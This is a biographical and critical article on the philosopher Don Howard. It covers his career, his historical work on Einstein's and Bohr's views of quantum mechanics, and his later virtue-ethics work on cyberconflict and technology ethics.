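# Don Howard: from the philosophy of physics to the ethics of technology

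## Education, academic posts and professional standing

Don Howard is a professor of philosophy at the University of Notre Dame, in Indiana. He trained in physics before turning to philosophy, and for some thirty years he wrote mostly about how Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr understood physics. From about 2011 he also worked on the ethics of technology, first on cyber conflict and later on robots, autonomous weapons and artificial intelligence. Historians of physics know him for the earlier work, while readers who follow AI are more likely to know him for his 2022 article "In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Weapons". His career is of interest mainly because he combined expertise in the foundations of quantum theory with later work on which decisions people should leave to machines.

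### The two fields

Philosophers of physics ask what the world would have to be like for a physical theory to be true, and how good the evidence for the theory is. The standard example is quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and light. Physicists use it to predict extremely accurately how often an experiment will give each possible result, but they still disagree about what the theory describes. They disagree, for example, about whether an electron has a definite position before anyone measures it, and whether the element of chance is a feature of nature or a gap in our knowledge. The rival answers mostly lead to the same predictions, so ordinary experiments cannot show which is right. Philosophers of physics work out what each answer implies and whether those implications are consistent.

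Howard usually approaches such questions historically, through letters, drafts and old textbooks. Much of his work therefore belongs to history and philosophy of science (HPS), which studies both how science developed and the significance of its theories, methods and evidence. The University of Pittsburgh's *Committee on Integrated History and Philosophy of Science* (2022) describes good HPS as "both historical and philosophical at the same time". Its standard is that the history must satisfy historians and the philosophy must satisfy philosophers, with no leniency for combining the two.

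A technology ethicist asks what people ought to do when they design, sell, regulate or use a technology, often before any law covers it. The *Don Howard* page of the University of Notre Dame's technology ethics centre lists Howard's topics as emerging weapons, robots, biotechnology, data and responsible innovation.

In this field Howard draws on virtue ethics, which starts from good character and trained habits, whereas the main alternatives start from rules or consequences. Suppose that a week before a hospital pump goes on sale, an engineer finds that its software will occasionally give a wrong dose. On a rule-based view, the engineer has a duty not to deceive the buyers and must report the fault, whatever the consequences of the delay. On a consequence-based view, the engineer should estimate how many patients the fault would harm and how many would suffer without the pump, then choose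 the option that harms fewer. A virtue ethicist asks what an honest and courageous engineer would do, and what training and workplace produce engineers who habitually report faults.

All of them may well recommend the same act here, but the virtue ethicist pays more attention to the years before the decision. A common objection is that this gives little help in a hard case, since two honest and courageous engineers can disagree. Defenders usually reply that applying rules well also takes the judgement that good training develops.

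### From physics to philosophy

Howard's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024), last updated that February, is the fullest record of his career. He studied at Lyman Briggs College, a residential college for science students at Michigan State University, and was in its first graduating class. When he received his B.Sc. in March 1971, he was already some months into a year of graduate physics and working as a teaching assistant in the physics department.

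He then left physics for philosophy, with a National Science Foundation graduate fellowship from 1971 to 1974. Boston University awarded him a master's degree in 1973 and a doctorate in January 1979. His supervisor was Abner Shimony (1928–2015), who held doctorates in both philosophy and physics. Shimony is best known for a 1969 result, published with John Clauser, Michael Horne and Richard Holt, that made a dispute about the meaning of quantum mechanics testable by experiment. John Bell had proved in 1964 that quantum mechanics predicts stronger correlations between distant particles than a large class of more intuitive theories permits, but his proof assumed perfect correlations, which no real apparatus produces. Shimony and his three colleagues derived a limit that doesn't need this assumption, and experiments have repeatedly found correlations that exceed it. Howard wrote for two collections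 in Shimony's honour, in 1997 and 2009, and wrote the American Philosophical Association's memorial note for him in 2015.

Howard's dissertation was titled *Complementarity and Ontology: Niels Bohr and the Problem of Scientific Realism in Quantum Physics*. Complementarity is Bohr's view that some descriptions of a quantum system are each needed but apply only under mutually exclusive experimental conditions. For instance, an apparatus that fixes a particle's position rules out the apparatus that would fix its momentum. Scientific realism is the view that successful theories are at least roughly true of a world that exists independently of us, including the parts nobody can see. The two views may conflict, because if a description holds only relative to an experimental arrangement, perhaps the theory is about our dealings with atoms and leaves open what atoms are. It would then lack an ontology,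 which is an account of what exists. Howard was still lecturing on complementarity more than forty years after the dissertation.

### Kentucky, with two periods away

Howard taught for a year in the department of English and humanities at Western New England College and for another year at the University of Lowell. In August 1978, five months before he received his doctorate, he became an assistant professor at the University of Kentucky. He was promoted to associate professor in 1984 and full professor in 1993, and he chaired the philosophy department from June 1993 until he left in June 1997. His courses there extended well beyond physics to the history of the Vienna Circle (the group of philosophers and scientists who shaped philosophy of science between the wars), symbolic logic, feminist philosophy of science and the work of the American philosopher Richard Rorty.

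He took leave twice. In 1980–81 he was at Columbia University, where he held a Mellon postdoctoral fellowship in the Society of Fellows in the Humanities and lectured in the philosophy department. Between 1985 and 1987 he was back in Boston, where he had a grant to study Einstein's philosophy of science and worked as assistant editor of Einstein's collected papers.

Howard's own CV is the only source for his early teaching jobs, the dates of his promotions and his years as chair at Kentucky. Other institutions' records support the outline of his career. SOF/Heyman's *Don Howard* page at Columbia lists his fellowship, and newsletters from the early 1990s give Kentucky as his university. These records give no reason to doubt the CV's account of his posts, though the CV and other sources differ on some dates and titles in his work for learned societies.

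### Notre Dame and its HPS programme

Howard moved to Notre Dame as a full professor in July 1997 and became director of its graduate programme in HPS the same month. He ran the programme until June 2007 and again from July 2008 to June 2011, thirteen years in all. The Reilly Center's *Don Howard* page confirms the directorship but gives no dates, so the exact years again come from his CV. After stepping down, he directed the Reilly Center, the university's centre for science, technology and values, until 2014.

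Howard's CV lists fifteen dissertations that he supervised at Notre Dame between 2001 and 2022, three of them with a co-director. The earliest is on how the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz experimented on hearing. Others deal with black holes, computer simulation as a kind of experiment, and gravitational-wave astronomy. Dissertations on ethics came towards the end, with one on climate engineering in 2020 and one in 2022 on what neuroscience can contribute to machine ethics.

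Howard also tried to keep the history and philosophy of science connected. Historians and philosophers of science in North America had long held joint conferences, but by about 2000, according to the University of Pittsburgh, the two groups shared little more than a hotel. Howard and John Norton, a philosopher of physics at Pittsburgh, recruited a committee of nineteen scholars to run a conference series for work that belonged to both disciplines. The first meeting took place at Pittsburgh in 2007 and the next at Notre Dame in 2009. Every session was for the whole audience, which limited the number of speakers and kept historians and philosophers from splitting into separate groups. The series continued after Howard and Norton gave up its leadership in 2015.

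### HOPOS and the question of its founding date

The organisation most closely tied to Howard's name is HOPOS, the International Society for the History of Philosophy of Science. Its members study what earlier philosophers and scientists believed about theories, evidence and method. The name is easy to confuse with HPS (history and philosophy of science), and in practice the two fields overlap, because it is hard to study a scientist's ideas about method apart from the science.

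Accounts differ on when the International Society for the History of Philosophy of Science (HOPOS) began. The University of Notre Dame philosophy department's biography, *Don Howard*, makes him a co-founder in 1990, while his CV has him on the steering committee only from 1993. The society's history explains most of the gap. It says that Howard led a group, including Richard Creath, Alan Richardson and David Stump, that began to discuss how to promote research on the subject at the Philosophy of Science Association's meeting in Minneapolis in October 1990. The group set up a working group in the summer of 1992, adopted a formal structure in October 1994 and took its present name in 2003.

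The summer of 1992 is therefore the best date for the founding of HOPOS, though the first talks took place in 1990. The strongest evidence is the group's first newsletter, of January 1993, whose editors (Howard among them) wrote of "the establishment of HOPOS in the summer of 1992". HOPOS's *The Listserv, Website, & Newsletter* complicates this by dating the email list to 1990 and crediting Howard with moderating it for eighteen years, whereas Howard claims only 1992 to 2007. His dates fit the newsletter better, since it reported that the first announcements of the group went out the previous summer.

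Sources also disagree about Howard's service on the HOPOS steering committee. Howard lists himself as a member from 1993 to 2004 and as chair in 1993–94. HOPOS's *Past Officers* lists him on the committee from 1994 and names Stump as its first chair. The society probably counts only from October 1994, when its formal structure began. Before that, an informal committee of four, including Howard, ran the group from day to day.

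For decades many philosophers of science had worked from what they called the "received view", which treated a scientific theory as a set of axioms tied to observations by rules. By 1990 that consensus had broken up, and some in the group thought that, with the discipline unsure of its direction, it was time to study how it had got there. Others, according to the newsletter, just loved history. To the founders' surprise, the group grew from about 100 members in January 1993 to some 660 by October 1994, counting subscribers to the email list and the printed newsletter. It held its first conference in Virginia in April 1996, with Howard as co-chair of the programme committee, and met at Notre Dame in 1998.

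In 2010, with a donation from William Eckhardt, the founder of a trading company, the society reached an agreement with the University of Chicago Press to publish a journal, *HOPOS*. The first issue appeared in spring 2011. Howard calls himself a founding co-editor; more exactly, according to the society, Rose-Mary Sargent was editor-in-chief and Howard was one of three associate editors. The society has announced that the journal will move to Cambridge University Press in 2027 and become fully open access.

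### Standing among physicists, and the present position

Howard's main professional honour is his election in 2007 as a Fellow of the American Physical Society, on the recommendation of its Forum on the History of Physics. According to Physics Today's *APS Elects Fellows for 2007* (2007), a specialist committee assesses the nominations, a society-wide committee reviews them, and the society's council elects the Fellows. The society cited Howard's "ground-breaking studies of the interplay between physics and philosophy of science", especially those on Einstein and Bohr, as well as the conferences he had organised and the book series he had edited. The award therefore recognised his historical scholarship and institution-building rather than research in physics.

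He later chaired the same forum, from May 2013 to April 2014, when it had about 3,500 members, roughly seven per cent of the American Physical Society. The society's *Minutes of the Annual Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2014) show him chairing a morning meeting that included planning for the centenary of general relativity and a discussion of social media. He and a colleague offered to seek closer ties with the History of Science Society. In 2016 and 2017 he chaired the American Physical Society's Committee on the International Freedom of Scientists, which takes up the cases of scientists whose rights are under threat.

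As of August 2026, Howard was still on Notre Dame's list of experts for journalists. His page there, Notre Dame News' *Don Howard*, gives his title as Professor of Philosophy and lists his specialities as the ethics of emerging technologies, artificial intelligence, robots' rights and philosophy of science, but not physics. Universities can be slow to update such pages, so the listing is good but not conclusive evidence that he still holds the post. The latest course on Howard's own home page, *Don Howard*, is a spring 2024 graduate seminar on the history of the philosophy of science from the Scientific Revolution to 1900.

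## Historical research on Einstein and Bohr

In most of his historical papers, Howard tries to establish what a physicist argued, rather than how later textbooks present the argument. Published papers may not show this accurately, because co-authors compromise and authors leave out assumptions that seem obvious to them. Howard therefore reads them alongside letters and drafts in chronological order, and makes his own translations where he finds the standard English ones faulty. He then works out which premises the argument needs. Most of his critics disagree with him about this last step, which is philosophy rather than history.

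### The Einstein editions

According to his CV, Howard helped edit three volumes of *The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein* (Princeton University Press), the standard edition of Einstein's writings and letters. He was an assistant editor of volume 2 (1989), which contains the writings up to 1909, including the 1905 papers on relativity and light quanta. He was a contributing editor of volume 3 (1994), on the years after 1909, and of volume 17, on June 1929 to November 1930, which was due out in 2024. Editors of such volumes work in teams to date the documents, identify the people and books Einstein mentions, and explain the physics in notes. Howard names fourteen colleagues on volume 17.

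He also co-edits *Einstein Studies*, a book series from Boston University's Center for Einstein Studies. Sixteen volumes had appeared by 2020, and two more were forthcoming in February 2024. Howard and the physicist John Stachel edited the first (1989), on the history of general relativity (Einstein's theory of gravity), and the eighth (2000), on Einstein's life up to 1909. Most of the others collect conference papers, often on general relativity.

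### Einstein's own argument against quantum mechanics

In May 1935 Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen published the EPR paper. They argued that quantum mechanics is incomplete, that it leaves out something real. Physicists describe a quantum system by a wave function, and no wave function gives a particle both an exact position and an exact momentum. EPR imagined two particles, A and B, that interact and then move far apart. A physicist who measures A's position can predict B's position with certainty, and one who measures A's momentum can predict B's momentum. Neither measurement disturbs B. EPR held that any quantity one can predict with certainty, without disturbing the system, corresponds to something real. They concluded that B has both a position and a momentum, which quantum mechanics cannot describe together.

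Nobody can measure A's exact position and exact momentum on the same occasion, so this argument needs a further assumption to conclude that B has both at once.

In *Einstein on Locality and Separability* (1985), Howard argued that the 1935 Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen paper did not present Einstein's own argument, although readers usually assumed it did. He relied on a letter Einstein sent to the physicist Erwin Schrödinger on 19 June 1935. Arthur Fine, an American philosopher of physics, had pointed out its importance a few years earlier. In the letter, Einstein said that Podolsky had written the paper "for reasons of language" and that its main point was "buried by the erudition", then set out his own version of the argument.

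The argument is easiest to follow with spin. A detector at any angle finds that a particle's spin has one of two values, which are up or down if the detector is vertical and left or right if it is horizontal. Suppose two particles start out together so that detectors at the same angle always give opposite results.

  1. A physicist measures A vertically and gets "up". She now assigns B the wave function "down". On this description a vertical test of B is certain to give "down", while a horizontal test is a coin toss.
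  2. Had she measured A horizontally and got "left", she would have assigned B the wave function "right". The horizontal test would then be certain and the vertical one a coin toss.
  3. By separability, B has a real state of its own.
  4. By locality, her choice of what to do to A cannot immediately change that state. B's real state is therefore the same in both cases.
  5. Two different wave functions now describe one real state. If the wave function were a complete description, each real state would have exactly one, so it is incomplete.

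Einstein derived a contradiction from completeness together with separability and locality, whereas EPR tried to identify a particular piece of reality that the theory omits. He therefore did not need to show that B has a definite spin in either direction, and his argument avoids the gap in EPR's. He told Schrödinger that he didn't care whether the two wave functions corresponded to definite values of anything measurable, as long as they differed.

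Einstein needed a stricter standard of completeness than EPR, which required only that everything real have a counterpart in the theory. He also ruled out two wave functions for one real state. Some differences between wave functions have no physical significance, but Howard argues that these two give different predictions for tests on system B.

In the 1935 letter Einstein relied on a single "separation principle". Howard finds no clear distinction between its two parts, separability and locality, until the autobiographical notes of 1946–47. There Einstein considered and rejected two ways to escape his conclusion: either measuring one particle changes the other "telepathically", or distant things have no independent real states. In a 1948 essay he gave separability and locality a paragraph each. Fine did not think the distinction was present in the letter. Howard conceded that it was only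 implicit there, so his reading of Einstein's 1935 position relies on what Einstein wrote later.

The distinction matters for the debate with Bohr, who on Howard's reading chose the second option. Bohr's reply to EPR granted that measuring A does not mechanically disturb B, but denied that one can describe B's reality apart from the whole experimental arrangement. Einstein later summarised Bohr's position as a refusal to give the two particles separate states. Howard sides with Bohr. He does not share Einstein's doubts about quantum mechanics, but he thinks Einstein identified exactly what the theory requires us to give up.

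Howard also traced the worry back well before 1935. *“Nicht Sein Kann Was Nicht Sein Darf,” or the Prehistory of EPR* argues that the standard histories had missed Einstein's main early reason for doubt, which concerned systems with several parts. By 1925 Einstein had worked out the statistics of a gas whose particles do not behave independently. Two independent particles placed at random in two boxes share a box half the time. In the simplest case of Einstein's statistics, the three distributions (both left, both right, one in each) are equally likely, so the particles share a box two times in three, even though no force pulls them together.

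### Howard's reading of the Bell experiments

Bell's theorem gave Howard a way to apply Einstein's two principles to laboratory results. Let a and b be the results at two distant detectors, i and j the detector settings, and λ the full state of the pair before measurement. Bell derived his limit on the correlations from this condition:

P(a, b | i, j, λ) = P(a | i, λ) × P(b | j, λ)

The philosopher Jon Jarrett proved that it is equivalent to two simpler conditions taken together. One is that the setting on one side makes no difference to the probabilities on the other, so that P(a | i, j, λ) = P(a | i, λ), and likewise for b. The other is that, given λ and both settings, learning one result tells you nothing more about the other:

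P(a, b | i, j, λ) = P(a | i, j, λ) × P(b | i, j, λ)

Howard identified the condition about settings with locality and the condition about results with separability. He sketched the idea in 1985, developed it in a 1989 essay on holism and the Bell experiments, and maintained it in *Spacetime and Separability*, one of his papers for Shimony. Experimental results exceed Bell's limit, so at least one condition must be false. Howard kept locality because he thought giving it up would conflict with special relativity. In his view, physicists had puzzled over how one particle affects another without asking "whether there really are two systems, or just one".

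In general relativity, the gravitational field has a definite value at every point of space-time, which gives each point a separate state. Howard accepted that this cannot be the fundamental description if separability is false. He proposed that physicists look for a quantity defined only over whole regions and use quantum correlations to decide which regions count as one system. He admitted that he had no clear idea what form this quantity would take.

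Winsberg and Fine (2003), in *Quantum Life*, accepted Howard's definition of separability but not his equation for it. If two separate states "wholly determine" the joint state, some rule must lead from the first two to the third, but Winsberg and Fine saw no reason why that rule must be multiplication. In their counterexample, each detector has two settings, and the chance that both results are "up" is 0 when the detectors are parallel and 3/8 for the three other combinations. The three larger chances minus the smallest come to 9/8, which exceeds Bell's limit of 1.

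Winsberg and Fine suppose that the pairs come in two equally common hidden states. In one, the chance of "up" on either side is 0.5 at the first setting and 0.375 at the second; in the other, it is 0.5 and 0.625. A rule can then give the chance of "up" on both sides as 0 when both separate chances are 0.5, and 0.375 for every other combination. Averaging over the two states reproduces the quantum predictions exactly, and neither side's chances depend on the other side's setting.

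The example refutes the claim that separability logically requires multiplication. It's less convincing as an account of nature, because the rule is in effect a look-up table for one experiment. Winsberg and Fine also give a general rule, which counts the detector setting as part of each local state, but that rule uses only the two angles, so it is hard to see what the particles' own states contribute.

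Henson (2013), in *Non-separability does not relieve the problem of Bell's theorem*, raised a different objection. Bell's proof requires that settings and results occur in definite places, but λ may be anything, including a wave function with no location. Separability is therefore not a premise, and giving it up does not block the proof. Henson thinks Howard could claim to have saved locality only because he followed Jarrett in equating the condition about settings with a ban on faster-than-light signals. The two are not equivalent, because in the pilot-wave theory of Louis de Broglie and David Bohm a distant setting affects results, yet nobody can use the effect to send a message.

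Henson has the better case on Bell's theorem. Howard can still say that Bell's condition demands more than locality, but he needs an independent reason to prefer the weaker meaning of "locality", and relativity provides one only if signalling is all it forbids. Belousek, in *Bell’s Theorem, Nonseparability and Spacetime Individuation in Quantum Mechanics*, likewise called Howard's argument "less than compelling". Jarrett himself later distinguished two meanings of "separability" in *On the Separability of Physical Systems* (2009). He equated the condition about results with separability for probabilities, but not with separability for "elements of physical reality", which was closer to Einstein's concern.

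Henson also doubted Howard's reading of Einstein, suggesting that Einstein required only that each event have a location. The evidence here favours Howard, because in the 1935 letter Einstein wrote that the real state of the pair "consists precisely" of the real states of A and B, which is separability in the full sense.

### What kind of realist was Einstein?

Separability also bears on Einstein's realism, the subject of two further papers by Howard, "Einstein and Duhem" (1990) and "Was Einstein Really a Realist?" (1993). Pierre Duhem was a French physicist and philosopher who held that experiments test theories only as wholes. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers could have blamed Newton's law of gravity, but they proposed an unseen planet and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed, some again proposed a hidden planet, but there was none, and Einstein's new theory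 of gravity explained the orbit. The stray orbit alone did not show which assumption to change in either case. Howard also suggested that Duhem's ideas reached Einstein through Friedrich Adler, who translated Duhem's main book into German in 1908 and was Einstein's neighbour in Zurich.

If several repaired theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists must choose among them on other grounds, such as simplicity. In a review of Fine's book *The Shaky Game*, Howard (1991) applied this point to Einstein's realism. Most present-day scientific realists expect science to approach a single best theory in the long run, but Einstein's realism allowed that several theories might remain equally correct as far as experience can tell. His realism still had physical content, because he wanted theories in which things in different places have their own states. He explained in a 1948 letter to the physicist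 Max Born that he could not otherwise see what physics was supposed to describe.

Fine and Howard agree on a good deal. Fine had already argued that Einstein treated realism as a programme for building theories and judged it by the success of whole theories. Howard praised this account but complained that it left out choice between theories and gave too much weight to determinism, the view that the present state of the world fixes its future. Wolfgang Pauli, another founder of quantum mechanics, reported in 1954 that Einstein had told him "emphatically many times" that determinism was not fundamental. Einstein made a similar remark to his old friend Michele Besso in 1950.

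Fine had already pointed out that Einstein, in the letter to Besso, also asks for strict laws that are "not statistical". Howard suggested that Einstein could have wanted strict laws about the tendencies of individual particles, with the outcomes left open, but he did not claim that Einstein held this view. The letters support Howard on which demand came first for Einstein, but they don't show that Einstein was ready to give up determinism.

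In *Albert Einstein as a Philosopher of Science* (2005), written for physicists in Physics Today, Howard argued more broadly that Einstein's lifelong engagement with philosophy shaped how he did physics, whereas physicists now get almost no philosophical training.

### Bohr's classical concepts

Bohr insisted that physicists must describe experiments in "classical" terms, but never made his reasons very clear. Howard's 1994 paper "What Makes a Classical Concept Classical?" opens with a complaint to Bohr about this, reproduced in the PhilPeople directory: "I cannot understand on what you base it". The usual interpretation is that instruments are large and obey the physics of Newton and Maxwell. Howard proposed instead that a description is classical when it treats the instrument and the object as separable. Observers need this separability to say unambiguously which properties belong to the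 object. In quantum mechanics, however, the two are not separable, because measurement entangles them in a joint state that cannot be broken down into separate states.

Howard's solution depends on the experimental arrangement, as the pair of spinning particles shows. If both detectors are vertical, the entangled pairs give the same results as a mixed collection in which every particle has its own state, with half the pairs A-up and B-down and half A-down and B-up. If both detectors are horizontal, that collection would give matching results half the time, while real entangled pairs never match, so one needs a different collection, of left–right and right–left pairs. Each separable description is correct for only one arrangement, as Bohr's complementarity would lead one to expect. Howard had worked on such mixtures since his student days. *Papers, Presentations, and Manuscripts*, a list on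 his website, includes a theorem about them from an appendix to his dissertation.

This gives Bohr's doctrine a precise meaning and connects it with the dispute over separability. But it is a reconstruction, as Howard acknowledges in his subtitle, since Bohr did not explain himself in terms of mixtures. The historian Kristian Camilleri and the physicist Maximilian Schlosshauer offered a less technical reading in their 2015 paper "Niels Bohr as Philosopher of Experiment". They think Bohr was making a point about the purpose of instruments, namely that an experimenter who uses a device to learn about something else has to take its readings as definite. On their view, Bohr needed no theorem because he was not explaining how classical behaviour arises from quantum physics.

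### Who invented the Copenhagen interpretation?

Howard's *Who invented the “Copenhagen interpretation”?* (2004) argues that the single "Copenhagen interpretation" often presented in textbooks was not Bohr's view. Textbooks usually say that Bohr and Werner Heisenberg worked it out in the late 1920s, and that it holds that a measurement makes the wave function "collapse" to one result and gives the observer a special part. Bohr's account of measurement did not use collapse and gave the observer's mind no privileged role. According to Howard, the unified doctrine was invented in the mid-1950s, mainly by Heisenberg. Critics such as Bohm and the philosopher Karl Popper then spread it because a single orthodoxy suited their own arguments.

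The dates are consistent with this account. Heisenberg wrote of a "Copenhagen spirit" in 1930, but he probably introduced the name "Copenhagen interpretation" in a 1955 essay for Bohr's seventieth birthday. Einstein's 1935 letter to Schrödinger is further evidence that contemporaries could tell the views apart. In it, he illustrated incompleteness with a ball in one of two closed boxes, and distinguished Bohr's position from the view that the ball is in neither box until someone looks. Einstein thought that Bohr, whom he nicknamed "the talmudist", dismissed the question of where the ball really was.

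Howard also suggested a motive. Heisenberg had worked on Germany's wartime nuclear project and had lost much of his standing in Bohr's circle, and speaking for "Copenhagen" was a way to regain his place. This motive is harder to establish than the difference in doctrine, and Camilleri (2009), in *Constructing the myth of the Copenhagen interpretation*, gave more weight to politics. He traces the making of the myth to the 1950s, when Soviet Marxists attacked quantum mechanics and physicists such as Heisenberg and Bohr's collaborator Léon Rosenfeld defended it. But Rosenfeld disliked the new label because it implied that other interpretations were possible.

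Camilleri's account changes the explanation but supports Howard's main claim, that the single doctrine came later than the 1920s. However, Bohr, Heisenberg and their allies did agree that quantum mechanics was complete, or as complete as a theory of atoms could be, the claim that Einstein attacked. They disagreed about why it was complete and what happens in a measurement.

Howard returned to the subject in 2022 with the chapter on the Copenhagen interpretation in *The Oxford Handbook of the History of Quantum Interpretations*. The idea of a unified doctrine persists despite the criticism. In *There is no Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics*, Bolzenetti describes the interpretation as a patchwork of competing ideas that still dominates textbooks and surveys.

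## The Reilly Center and the move into technology ethics

In December 2010 Howard lectured at Virginia Tech on Einstein as a philosopher of science. The next talk on his CV, less than eight weeks later, was about cyberwarfare and the laws of armed conflict. His change of field was more gradual than these titles suggest. It took several years, and he had been interested in the social responsibilities of science for much longer.

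### Signs of the interest before 2011

Howard's early publications include little on the ethics of science and technology. AI and Faith, a group that brings religious thinkers into debates about artificial intelligence, credits him with "over three decades" of writing and teaching on the subject, which may be true of his teaching. "Commoner on Reductionism", the first relevant paper, was published in 1979 in the first volume of the journal *Environmental Ethics*. Barry Commoner, an American biologist and environmental campaigner, blamed the damage done by modern technology partly on scientists' habit of studying the parts of nature in isolation. His argument concerns scientific method as much as ethics. Howard lists nothing further on the ethics of science or technology until November 1996, when he spoke on social responsibility at the Philosophy of Science Association's meeting in Cleveland.

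After that he returned to the subject regularly. In July 2003 he and two German colleagues, Martin Carrier and Peter Weingart, ran a conference at Bielefeld on science and values, which led to a book in 2008. In autumn 2005 he and the physicist Michael Wiescher organised a lecture series at Notre Dame on nuclear weapons. Howard's lecture was about the Cold War, and its subtitle, "How I Learned to Start Worrying and Hate the Bomb", reversed that of the film *Dr. Strangelove*. He also taught a course on the moral choices of atomic scientists, according to his Notre Dame biography, and led ethics workshops for undergraduates doing summer research in physics.

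### How philosophy of science lost its politics

Most of this early work was historical, including two papers on how philosophers of science had stopped taking part in politics. "Two Left Turns Make a Right" (2003) covers mid-twentieth-century North America. In the 1930s several leading philosophers of science wanted their work to serve social reform. They included Otto Neurath, a socialist economist in the Vienna Circle, and the American philosopher John Dewey. By the end of the 1950s the field had become technical and politically neutral, and most of its members thought values were a subject for other fields.

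Howard's explanation is partly philosophical. Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher who emigrated to the United States, distinguished how a scientist arrives at an idea from whether the evidence justifies it. On this view, politics may influence which ideas scientists think of but should not influence how they judge them. Neurath agreed with Duhem that evidence may not settle the choice between theories, and thought that scientists may then reasonably consider which theory better serves their social aims. Reichenbach's view prevailed during the Cold War, when American academics could lose their jobs for left-wing opinions.

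"Better Red than Dead" (2009) drew on this history to call for, in the words of its subtitle, "Putting an End to the Social Irrelevance of Postwar Philosophy of Science". The history is open to dispute. Sarah Richardson, a historian and philosopher of science, argued the same year that Neurath and his Vienna Circle colleague Rudolf Carnap held strong political views but never built a political philosophy of science. If she is right, the discipline had less to give up than Howard supposed.

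Howard later made the stronger claim that experts have a duty to act on what they know. He put it in the title of a March 2014 blog post, "The Scientist qua Scientist Has a Duty to Advocate and Act", which adapts the title of a 1953 paper by the philosopher Richard Rudner. Rudner had argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgements, because they must decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Howard developed his claim in lectures from 2020 and in "The Obligation to Act", a 2021 article in *American Scientist*.

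The historical papers answer one objection to such a duty. If neutrality was a product of the mid-century, experts cannot defend their silence by saying that science has always required it. But showing that the duty exists also requires a moral premise, such as that people who can foresee a harm have a special responsibility to warn others. Even then, an epidemiologist, for example, may be able to predict how many infections will follow if schools reopen, but has no special authority on how to weigh them against lost lessons.

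### 2011 and the Reilly Center

Howard gave the cyberwarfare talk on 26 January 2011 in San Diego, at the annual meeting of the International Society for Military Ethics. In July he became chair of the cyberconflict group at CETMONS, a consortium that studies emerging technologies, military operations and national security. That month he also became director of the Reilly Center, which brings together people from the sciences, engineering and the humanities to work on the ethical and social effects of science and technology. His interest in cyberwarfare therefore began before his directorship.

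Howard kept up his work on physics. Of the twenty academic and professional talks on his CV for the three academic years from 2010 to 2013, only two were about the ethics of technology. Over the next three years, fifteen out of twenty-two were. The change was fairly quick but not sudden, and most of it came after he had been director for two years. In 2011 Howard, who had been writing about the political commitments of past philosophers, began a new kind of work, advising soldiers and engineers on what to do.

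In April 2014, near the end of his directorship, Howard organised its largest event, a two-day conference at Notre Dame called "Ahead of the Curve", on how to anticipate the ethical, legal and social problems of new weapons. The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, published a report on the same subject that year. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, had commissioned it. Howard and Robert Latiff, a retired major general, then turned the report into training materials for people already working in the field. The materials appeared in 2015 and included slides for courses of two, four and eight hours, a 34-page briefing book and a 28-page bibliography.

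Howard also won two grants from the National Science Foundation to train Notre Dame's graduate students in ethics. The first, "Citizen-Scientists as Agents of Change", ran from July 2014 to August 2019 and aimed to prepare people to train others. The second, "Cultivating Leaders for Ethical STEM", which he held with three colleagues, ran from January 2015 to December 2019. Both started after he stepped down as director. His undergraduate courses at Notre Dame came to include robot ethics, data ethics and the ethics of emerging weapons. Between 2013 and 2018 he also co-directed a summer seminar on science and responsibility for school pupils.

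Howard's CV gives the aims of the two grants but no results. In a 2018 lecture he described the first programme as a virtue ethics approach, which would make its results hard to measure. A test at the end of a course can show whether students know the rules on plagiarism or conflicts of interest, but to find out whether they had acquired better habits, researchers would have to follow them into their careers and compare them with similar students who had no such training.

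### Training the cyber operator

Howard's first full argument for virtue in a technical setting is "Virtue in Cyberconflict", a chapter in *The Ethics of Information Warfare* (2014), edited by the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo. The chapter grew out of a 2012 conference at the US Naval Academy. Matteo Martemucci, an Air Force officer who had commanded a network attack squadron, said there that because the law on cyber operations was incomplete and decisions had to be made very quickly, the service depended on the "integrity" of its operators more than it did with many other technologies. Howard and Charles Dunlap, a retired general, pressed him on whether this was a good thing.

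Howard answers that it can be, if the operators are well trained. Suppose an attacker has hijacked a private company's server in a neutral country. An operator's chance to shut it down may pass before a military lawyer can rule on whether the server is a lawful target. Better law would not remove this difficulty, because someone would still have to apply it. A person with a settled habit of acting well does not need to work through a rule first. Howard means intellectual habits as well as moral ones and, following Aristotle, he includes scientific knowledge, technical skill and practical wisdom.

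He proposed building these habits the way airlines train pilots. Operators would first learn the basic skills by drill, then spend many hours in simulators that present moral problems as well as technical ones, and be recertified from time to time. Each beginner would work beside a veteran, as a co-pilot does. Howard admitted he did not know how the American armed forces trained their operators.

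In his main example, an operator has broken into the server of a bank in a Gulf state and found the hidden money of a terrorist organisation. One keystroke would cripple the organisation. Ten seconds before the bank's software cuts off access, the operator notices that the money is mixed with the concealed holdings of a dozen American companies, and that the same keystroke would cost them billions of dollars. Howard sets out the considerations, from the companies' property rights to the lives of possible victims, but never says what the operator should do.

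This is a weakness in the proposal. Instructors can use a simulator to train good responses only if they agree on which responses are good. Once they agree, commanders could instead issue those responses as standing orders. Speed is a reason to settle hard cases in advance, but not a reason to prefer virtues to rules.

Howard's better argument is that no list of orders covers every case, but an experienced person can see how a new case resembles an old one. How far to trust that ability depends on the work. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that people develop reliable intuitions only where situations follow regular patterns and they get clear feedback on their judgements. Pilots usually have both, but cyber operators may never learn whom an attack harmed, and a simulator can show them only the consequences its designers thought of.

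### Communities online

The 2014 chapter is about soldiers under command. "Civic Virtue and Cybersecurity" (2017), which Howard first gave as a lecture in October 2012, extends the approach to everyone who uses the internet. Discussions of online security usually start from rights, such as privacy or access to the internet. Howard objects that a civil right needs an authority to grant and enforce it, but online groups cross borders and mostly have no such authority. Estonia, for example, has declared internet access a human right but cannot secure it for an Estonian who crosses into Russia.

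Howard recommends starting from civic virtues, the habits that serve a community and that the community sustains. The political theorist Michael Walzer had listed five: loyalty, service, civility, tolerance and participation. Howard adds comity, or mutual courtesy, and peaceableness. This approach treats internet access as a question of what people need to take a full part in a community's life. Officials should provide access for the same reason that election officials should help people reach the polls. The approach also permits restrictions, so a provider may cut off a laptop that criminals have taken over and are using to attack banks, even though its owner did nothing wrong.

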